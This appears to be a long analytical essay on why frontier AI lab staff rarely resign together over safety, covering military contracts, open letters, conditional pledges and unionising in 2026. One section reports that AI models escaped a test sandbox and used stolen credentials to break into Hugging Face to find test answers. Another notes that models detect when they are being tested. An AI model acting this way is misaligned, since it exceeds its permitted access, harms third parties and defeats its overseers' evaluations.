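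Someone who threatens to leave and then stays also loses credibility. If a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee means the threat, and an 80% chance that an employee who means it would leave, the manager expects a resignation with 40% probability. If the company then crosses the line and the employee stays, the manager should lower the chance that the employee meant it to about 17%, and the chance that a second threat would end in a resignation to about 13%. The same arithmetic applies to a group whose members all sign such a threat and then keep working.

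Employee protest can affect a company's relations with customers years later. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests in 2018, in which about a dozen people resigned and thousands signed a letter.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has defended a flexible approach, arguing that a company can't realistically write bright-line principles years in advance because it will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He preferred to earn trust inside Google and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up. He is probably right that some lines drawn in 2014 would look odd today. Turner replies that people adopt principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later, and that Hassabis's participation produced no binding limits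 in the April contract. A small group of employees who have agreed to act together must also choose between fixed and flexible lines. A flexible line lets them respond sensibly to events nobody foresaw, but it also lets each of them decide that it is too early to act.

Public pledges have also left room for interpretation. In 2018, 5,218 people signed a promise not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They included Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist. The signers did not say what they would do if their employer crossed the line. Turner thinks the signers at Google should now publicly explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, withdraw their signatures, or quit. A signer could answer that Google's contract merely fails to forbid such weapons and that selling a general-purpose model is not support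 for them. Many people would find that answer weak, but the pledge's wording allows it.

### The Pentagon's demand

The military disputes of 2026 were a fairer test of clear red lines. On 9 January the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two conditions from its existing contract, which barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February the Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk unless it dropped them by 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th. Anthropic kept the conditions, but in the same week it gave up its promise to halt development. The conditions were easier to keep than that promise because Anthropic could list the uses it would not allow.

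Staff at its rivals took up the same two lines in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to set aside their differences and refuse the Pentagon's demands together. The number of signatures rose quickly:

- Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 on 27 February.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the number at over 450, almost 400 of them from Google.
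- Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March.
- TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later gave nearly a thousand.

When Engadget counted, roughly 50 or 60 signers worked at OpenAI, a little over 1% of its staff. None of the signers committed to any action if the companies refused.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its spokesperson told NPR that the agreement kept the company's red lines, "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", according to Michigan Public (2026). Some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract's wording. An OpenAI employee who had signed the letter could therefore believe either that the company had kept its red lines or that it had crossed them.

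Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said she had deep respect for Altman and that her concern was mainly with the process. Her objection gave colleagues no demand to support, since the company could not deliberate longer over a contract it had already signed.

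At Google, Turner tried to stop a similar deal. He organised a petition asking Dean to oppose it, which about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. He then recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind signers of a court brief supporting Anthropic, and helped persuade Dean to sign too. The brief may have accomplished more than the petition, because some officials saw it as a sign that Google might back out again. Turner reasonably claims part of the credit for the Pentagon's hesitation.

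Google's managers kept telling Turner that the company would never accept such terms. In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI contracts. Google signed one anyway. The agreement says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner regards the wording as non-binding. Google never announced the deal internally, and he learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 pm.

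The company still had some limits. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although its official reason was a lack of resources. A manager could point to that decision to reassure a worried employee.

### Signatures, resignations and a union

Turner left Google after the deal without taking another job. He knew of one other person who resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones. The April letter had more than 600 signatures, less than a sixth as many as the Maven petition. There were more than 300 signatures for each of the two known resignations, close to the ratio of about 330 at Google in 2018.

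More people left later. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that in October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from Google DeepMind or were about to. One was Sofia Liguori, who had worked on using AI to save electricity, in a team that looked for beneficial uses of the technology. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she came to call her job "building the nice face of the devil". Her objection began with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. If there were six resignations in all, the ratio falls to about 100 to one, but these were serial exits, spread over half a year and prompted by different contracts.

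The clear lines therefore produced many signatures and a handful of resignations. This counts against the idea that vagueness alone explains the lack of joint exits, since everyone understood what a fully autonomous weapon was. But the test was imperfect, because staff could agree about the line and still disagree about whether the company had crossed it. Lawyers had written reassuring words into both contracts, and staff could not see how the military used the models. The April letter opposed signing any classified contract, which would have been a clearer line. Turner signed that letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

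Google's staff faced the other obstacles too, including shares and visas, and they knew that Google's rivals would supply the Pentagon. Turner concedes that xAI would have handed over its models whatever Google did, though he thinks an early refusal by Google might have brought OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition. Anyone whose main fear was human extinction could also regard the contract as secondary.

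Many of those who objected chose to organise inside the company. In May, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU reported that 98% had backed the bid, but only its members at DeepMind had voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The organisers wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU also described plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model.

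Google declined to recognise the unions and offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After those meetings, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing Wired. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that a vote was coming soon. DeepMind's position is that staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday, not over which contracts the company accepts.

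A right to refuse projects would make joint exits less likely. An employee who objects to military work could transfer to another team, and Google would keep both the employee and the contract. That is much better for the objector than unemployment, but it does little for someone who wants the company to stop doing military work.

### Pledges to leave if others do

Turner reckoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a threat from ten people it could hardly replace might be enough. He then decided that Dean alone would do. Several senior employees signalled that they would also take a stand if Dean did, which was a small conditional pledge with a trigger they would all have recognised. Dean signed the court brief and remains at Google. Turner infers from the contract's terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but he did not see what Dean said to Pichai.

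He avoided a larger group because Google could break it up. The company would only need to offer some of the most senior people a retention bonus of, say, $15 million each. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and stay.

The best-developed public proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, is for an industry-wide pledge. Each signer would promise to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed. Both numbers would be set after a survey of what researchers would accept. Signers would not have to resign. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, or do only safety research, and would keep their shares and visas if their employers tolerated it. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they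 could not rule out a catastrophe.

A signature count has an advantage over other triggers because everyone can see at once when the pledge takes effect, and nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous or a contract has a loophole. Requiring signatures at every lab also answers the objection that rivals would carry on.

That requirement is probably the proposal's main weakness as well. Its provisional list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would is about 21%. The Chinese researchers would face greater risks from their government than the others would from their employers. If the chance were only 20% at each of the two Chinese labs, the overall figure would fall to about 1%. Dropping those labs would make the trigger easier to reach, but some Western researchers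 might then refuse to sign for fear that China would catch up. Any one company could also stop the walkout everywhere by keeping its own count below N.

How much a company would have to pay to do that depends on how many people have signed beyond the threshold, N. If N is fifty and exactly fifty people have signed at a lab, one retention bonus is enough. If sixty have signed, the lab must win back eleven, which would cost $165 million at Turner's figure. A pledge that takes effect as soon as it reaches its threshold has no spare signatures, so organisers would do better to set N well above the number of people whose absence would stop the work. It also matters who signs, because fifty people who could not run a large training run would meet the threshold without slowing the lab.

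To protect signers, the author would publish the totals but not the names, and would call the labs "Org. A" or "Org. B". Staff would not know whether their lab was the one delaying the others. The organisers would also have to check that each signer really worked at a lab, and the author concluded that there was no risk-free way to verify a work email address. An encrypted system could instead reveal names only after enough people had signed, as one existing service does for reports of sexual assault. That would protect the first signers, who take the largest risk, but until the names came out nobody could judge whether the group included the people the lab needed. Anonymity would also let signers break their word without embarrassment.

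A second type of pledge would keep the red line but have a third party decide whether the company had crossed it. In a proposal on the forum LessWrong, employees at a lab would sign identical agreements to resign if the company crossed a stated line, and the third party would hold their names and tell the employer how many had signed. In the example of the fifty researchers, one announcement would replace 49 separate judgements, so they would all learn of the breach at the same time.

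The third party would need evidence, however, and employees' confidentiality agreements could prevent them from supplying it. A company could dispute the ruling as well as the wording. Its best response to a pledge would be to look for ways to do what it wanted without technically crossing the line, as lawyers did with autonomous weapons. If signers thought the ruling was wrong, they might not leave, and the arbiter would lose credibility just as an employee does by threatening to leave and then staying. Labs that publish independent reviews of their risk reports could make the arrangement easier, since employees might agree to act on a particular finding by the reviewer instead of appointing their own judge.

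It is also hard to decide how severe a red line should be. Few people will give up millions of dollars because a model misbehaved in a laboratory test, so a company would not fear a pledge with a low threshold. But by the time a lab crosses a line serious enough to justify mass resignation, it may be too late for resignations to help. The time in which they could help may also be shrinking, since progress might come to depend more on computing power than on researchers, as a commenter on the industry-wide proposal suggested.

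No conditional resignation pledge for frontier lab staff appears to have launched by early December 2026. The person who proposed an industry-wide pledge could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on. The first step is the survey, which would ask staff how worried they are and what they would sign. It probably needs a university or similar partner whose ethics board can approve questions about people's willingness to defy their employers. Even if too few people were willing to sign, staff would learn how many colleagues at other labs would stop work if they did, which they do not know now.

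## 2026: resignations, open letters and staff organising

With no pledge to sign, worried lab employees spent 2026 resigning one at a time, writing to the government, funding political campaigns and meeting in private. Some changed what their companies did and kept their jobs. Employees who can do that have less reason to leave, which may partly explain the absence of joint exits.

### The February resignations

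Two of the four departures in one week of February 2026 were those of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI. Some coverage called both safety resignations, but only Sharma's reasons come close to that description.

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and left on 9 February after two years. His resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, gives several motives. He felt he had achieved what he wanted at the company, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He thought the world was in peril from connected crises, including AI, and he hoped to study poetry. He also wrote that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", though he saw the same failing in himself and in society.

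In the letter, Sharma named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong. He had described his concerns in two internal documents, one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He said he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevented him. At least some of his colleagues could presumably read them, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why nobody visibly left with him.

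Hitzig explained her departure in a guest essay for the New York Times. According to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. An employee could object to the advertisements without thinking AI was dangerous, and many who did think it dangerous would probably not have quit over them. The remaining departures that week were those of two xAI co-founders, who said friendly goodbyes. Taken together, these departures were weaker evidence of alarm inside the labs than they seemed.

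### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced such escapes about a week apart.

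Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI has promised to stop development at that threshold until it has better controls. It did not confirm that its model had reached the threshold.

If any event so far should have triggered a joint exit over a red line, it was this one, because it was public and one company was plainly responsible. But only OpenAI could say whether the model met its definition of "critical", and it said it had already deactivated the unreleased system and restricted access to it. About a week after the disclosure, lab employees published a letter to the US government.

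The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Its signers argued that AI companies may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

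On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers from each of three companies with the number of people who list that company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprinted the result.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

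The LinkedIn headcount for OpenAI is probably far too high. If the company had about 4,500 employees that month, as The Information reported, nearly 8% of them signed. That share would be much closer to Anthropic's, and Anthropic's staff would look less unusual than in the table.

The number of signatories reached 1,224 the next day and had passed 1,300 by 9 September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. More than four in five had signed by the first evening, so the organisers must have gathered most of the names before publication. Staff at competing labs can evidently collect a thousand signatures privately and release them together. A conditional resignation pledge would also require collecting names privately, so reaching people at other companies is less of an obstacle than it seemed.

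The letter's signers included lab leaders against whom a walkout would have been directed. Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment also signed. Jan Leike, who had publicly complained about safety when he left OpenAI in 2024, signed as an Anthropic employee.

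Both companies then endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI's advance, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. xAI was the one large American lab conspicuously missing from the list of signers.

The letter won so many signatures partly because it asked for so little. One OpenAI signer wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while a colleague thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues superintelligence would probably kill everyone, said the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that its ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing about the risk. He may well be right about the politics, but the ambiguity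 also means we can infer almost nothing from the number of signers about how many would stop work, or what would make them do so.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Early in the week of 7 September, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In his post he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and said that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought Anthropic's staff had convinced themselves that they must build it first because no rival would be as careful.

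He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force the company to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. The models had also become harder to monitor because they now routinely detect when they are being tested. He attributed part of the pressure to race to "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

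A prediction of this kind is a poor basis for a joint exit, because Coxon's colleagues could fully agree with it and still have no particular reason to leave that week instead of the following spring. A specific event, such as a skipped safety test, would at least have given them a date to act on and something to demand.

Coxon could not have known at the time exactly how much he was giving up. His first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before the company listed on the stock market. He also criticised OpenAI while keeping his shares in it, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attack on a former employer's rival.

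According to Lambert, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert also suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the news, which Lambert considered normal practice. Lambert thought nobody, including Coxon, expected the post to spread as widely as it did, and that the summer's security breaches and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made the public readier to listen. There are no reports that Coxon asked any colleague to leave with him.

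Unlike earlier resignations, his drew public agreement from people still at the company, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

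*Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) summarises messages from an internal Anthropic group chat seen by The New York Times. One employee wrote that Coxon's post was "what we've all been saying", except that it was now public. Another was glad he had taken the discussion out of the chat.

About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google also described organising at their own companies. They said many people had used internal message channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to raise awareness of the risks. Some had urged senior executives to pause development until it could proceed safely.

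These accounts weaken the explanation that joint exits are rare because worried employees don't know how many colleagues feel the same way. At least some worried employees at Anthropic apparently did know. But reporters chose the two messages, and nobody outside the company knows how large the chat was or how many people in it disagreed. Lambert, who knows many people in the field, thought a substantial group of lab employees shared Coxon's views, but wasn't sure it was a majority. Employees who shared those views were not necessarily willing to leave, and someone planning a joint exit would need to know whether colleagues were willing.

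### Whether anyone followed him

As of early December, nobody appears to have publicly followed Coxon out of Anthropic. The closest case is Shaya Zarkesh, who published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November. Zarkesh had quit about three months earlier, probably before Coxon's post, so Coxon is unlikely to have prompted the decision.

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to operate computers and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Unlike Coxon, Zarkesh had worked there long enough for some shares to vest. Zarkesh left partly because of a loss of confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

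The letter's argument is about Anthropic's central justification for taking part in the race, which is that it is more likely than its rivals to do good. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead is itself good, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to defend. Zarkesh thinks this explains how the company moved from doubting whether it should work on capabilities at all to actively pushing towards AI that improves itself. It also gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because a kinder view of them would weaken its case for moving fast.

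Coxon had made much the same complaint about excessive suspicion of OpenAI. The two researchers left the same company within weeks of each other for overlapping reasons, apparently without coordinating, so their departures were a serial exit on a very small scale.

Zarkesh, who noted that few people leave Anthropic, said they recognised the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people outside. If that is typical, the people best placed to change colleagues' minds are those who have already left, and Anthropic has few of them. Employees who might be persuadable mostly hear from others who have the same reasons to stay. One person's account is weak evidence, though, and people who resign on principle also have a motive to conclude that those who stayed are deceiving themselves.

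In the letter, Zarkesh considers Anthropic extraordinarily well placed to influence AI for the better, provided it learns to trust its rivals enough to agree on how to slow down together. The letter is an attempt to change Anthropic from outside, and employees who agreed with it could act on it without resigning.

### Changes that staff won without leaving

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's staff won a concession over the company's involvement in politics. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums). Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees raised concerns about the company's links to the super PAC and about some of OpenAI's own policy work. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane,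 to clarify the relationship.

On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had previewed it to staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits employees with the change. Neither account mentions a resignation threat.

The concession may have been smaller than it looked. Transformer reported that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", while the company said it neither funded nor directed the group. Some employees wanted more. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that by July seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. They gave about $31,000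 each on average, a large sum for a political donation but a small fraction of the value of the shares they would forfeit by leaving. The Brockmans had given more than a hundred times the seven employees' total.

Staff may also have won a concession after the July letter. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated break-ins by their models, partly in response to growing concern among employees. The pause at OpenAI was brief or partial, since on 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, the company began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest public release at the time.

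Anthropic went further during the autumn. According to Zarkesh, it brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. A group of employees who had threatened to resign in August might have been satisfied with those terms. But it is impossible to say how far staff were responsible for them, because Coxon's post had frightened politicians and the public, and Amodei had already said publicly that he wanted tools to slow the industry down.

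### Whether pressure from inside takes the place of leaving

Pressure from inside can be a better choice than leaving even if it is less effective, because each employee gives up so little. In the earlier example of fifty researchers, leaving together raised the chance of a change of course by 40 percentage points and made each researcher $3 million better off. If staying and pressing their managers raised the chance by 30 points, each would gain the same $3 million.

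As researchers' unvested shares grow in value, a letter needs to raise the chance of a change by less to be as good for them as a walkout. If each researcher would forfeit $3 million by leaving, a joint exit would be worth a net $1 million to each, and they would do just as well by staying and raising the chance of a change by 10 percentage points.

The forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* gives another reason to prefer pressure from inside. One participant pointed out that resigning removes all of an employee's bargaining power with the company, and compared it to a nuclear bomb. Employees who stay can sign another letter if the first one fails.

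The events of 2026 partly support this explanation. Well over a thousand people signed a letter and stayed, and the companies made some concessions. Speaking publicly while still employed also became easier, so someone who mainly wants to warn the public now has less need to resign first. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo had to leave OpenAI and risk his vested shares to criticise it freely. In 2026 Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer's technology could kill everyone, and both kept their jobs, at least in the days that followed.

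But the letter probably didn't replace many resignations. Most signatories had probably never considered leaving, and many didn't want a pause. The letter was addressed to the government, so its demand was different from the one a walkout would have made, not just milder. Some employees privately asked their executives to pause, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them would otherwise have quit.

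Coxon's case also shows that resignation and pressure can reinforce each other. His departure led Hubinger and Marks to speak up, and their agreement made his warning harder to dismiss. If resignation were simply a substitute for pressure, his exit should have given colleagues less reason to speak up, since he had already delivered the message.

The record before 2026 is stronger evidence against the idea that open letters and other milder forms of pressure take the place of resignations. Joint exits over safety were just as rare then, when staff at the frontier labs had written far fewer letters about catastrophic risk. The one group that did leave, Anthropic's founders, had argued with OpenAI's leaders for years first. Most of the people who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 had already left their companies, so the letter could not have replaced their resignations. Having milder options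 probably keeps some people from leaving, especially those with a great deal to lose, but it cannot explain most of the gap between safety concerns and joint exits.

### Executives who agree with their staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff faced a board that refused to do what they wanted. Employees who wanted a slowdown in the summer of 2026 had no such opponent, because their chief executives said they wanted a slowdown too, or at least the means to arrange one. An Anthropic employee who threatened to leave unless the company supported pacing tools would have been demanding something Amodei had already endorsed by signing the letter.

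The executives' position also makes a threat to resign less useful. They already agreed with staff about the danger, so resignations could not change their minds about it, but they said that competition prevented any single company from slowing down. Staff could then only demand that their own company slow down alone. They disagree about that, because many of them think it would give the lead to a less careful lab. An executive who agrees with staff about the danger can therefore turn a dispute between employees and management into one among employees.

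If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, this agreement is sincere and goes back some time. He is well placed to know about Anthropic but less so about the other labs, and senior people are also freer to voice their fears than recent recruits.

The explanation applies only from July 2026, when executives publicly backed the pacing letter. There had been no walkout over catastrophic risk in the preceding years either, including at OpenAI in 2024, when Leike accused its leaders of neglecting safety. Google's managers openly defended a military contract that thousands of staff opposed in 2018, and signed one that hundreds had opposed in 2026. Only a small number resigned each time, so open disagreement with management was evidently not enough to make staff leave together.

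xAI offers a further comparison. Its leaders had not joined the July letter, so its staff had more reason to protest than those at Anthropic or OpenAI, but few or none of them signed and no group left over safety. People who worried about AI had probably avoided working there in the first place, so the case counts only slightly against the explanation.

OpenAI endorsed pacing in principle but started training a much stronger model within about a month. Its employees could have demanded that the company delay that run until it had explained the Hugging Face break-in to outside experts. This demand would have had a clear date and opponent, and would not have required OpenAI to stop permanently. No group is known to have made it publicly or threatened to leave over it.

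If governments ever build the pacing tools and a lab whose chief executive signed such a letter refuses to take part, its staff will be able to quote the chief executive against the decision. That dispute would be more like the one of November 2023 than anything in 2026 was.

### Organising as a step towards leaving

On the opposite reading, the letters and dinners of 2026 were preparation. People usually try less drastic options first. Google's staff sent a letter before any of them resigned in 2018, OpenAI's staff posted hearts before they threatened to quit, and Turner lobbied his managers before he left Google in 2026. On this view, lab employees in late 2026 were still at the letter-writing stage, and the encrypted chats were helping them form a group of people who trusted one another enough to act together. Anthropic's founders had such a group in 2020, while the safety researchers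 who left OpenAI in 2024 made no use of one.

Pressure from friends also increased after Coxon left. By the end of October, the belief that worried employees should simply quit was common enough in AI safety circles for Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, to argue that opinion had moved too far in that direction. He complained that newer members of the community had never heard a serious case for trying to help careful labs stay ahead, and that older ones treated it with scorn. Mowshowitz began his reply by saying that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should maybe stop. Many lab employees have friends in these circles and may now lose some of their respect by staying, which would slightly reduce the net cost of leaving (C) in the inequality qB > C.

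The timing so far counts against this reading. At Google in 2018, resignations followed the letter within about two months, and at OpenAI in 2023 the whole crisis lasted five days. No group left any lab over the danger of AI in the more than four months between "Pacing the Frontier" and early December 2026. But employees had an unusual reason to wait. Anthropic's staff can sell their shares only in stages during 2027, and Nolan reported in September that OpenAI's listing had slipped towards 2027. A group that intended to leave would have good reason to keep quiet until then, so silence in 2026 doesn't show whether any group intends to.

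By December, organising had got furthest at Google DeepMind in London. Steinhorn reports that two anonymous supporters of the union were partly inspired by Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which had no leader or public personality. If Google didn't know who the organisers were, it would struggle to break up the group with retention bonuses, the tactic Turner had feared. The disadvantage is that Google also can't tell whether any of them would be hard to replace.

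Unions aim to improve their members' position in jobs they intend to keep, so a union is not an obvious route to a joint exit. But a research strike would let DeepMind's staff withhold their work without giving up their shares or visas, which may be better than resigning for a group that wants to put pressure on a lab. It would also give members practice in acting together and a count of how many took part, which nobody at the American labs has.

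John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union told Wired that Google had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). The arbitration committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support for a ballot, and Google would have to respect the result of any ballot. If the unions win and the company still refuses to bargain over its contracts, the organisers, this time knowing how many colleagues voted with them, will have to choose between striking, dropping the demand and leaving.
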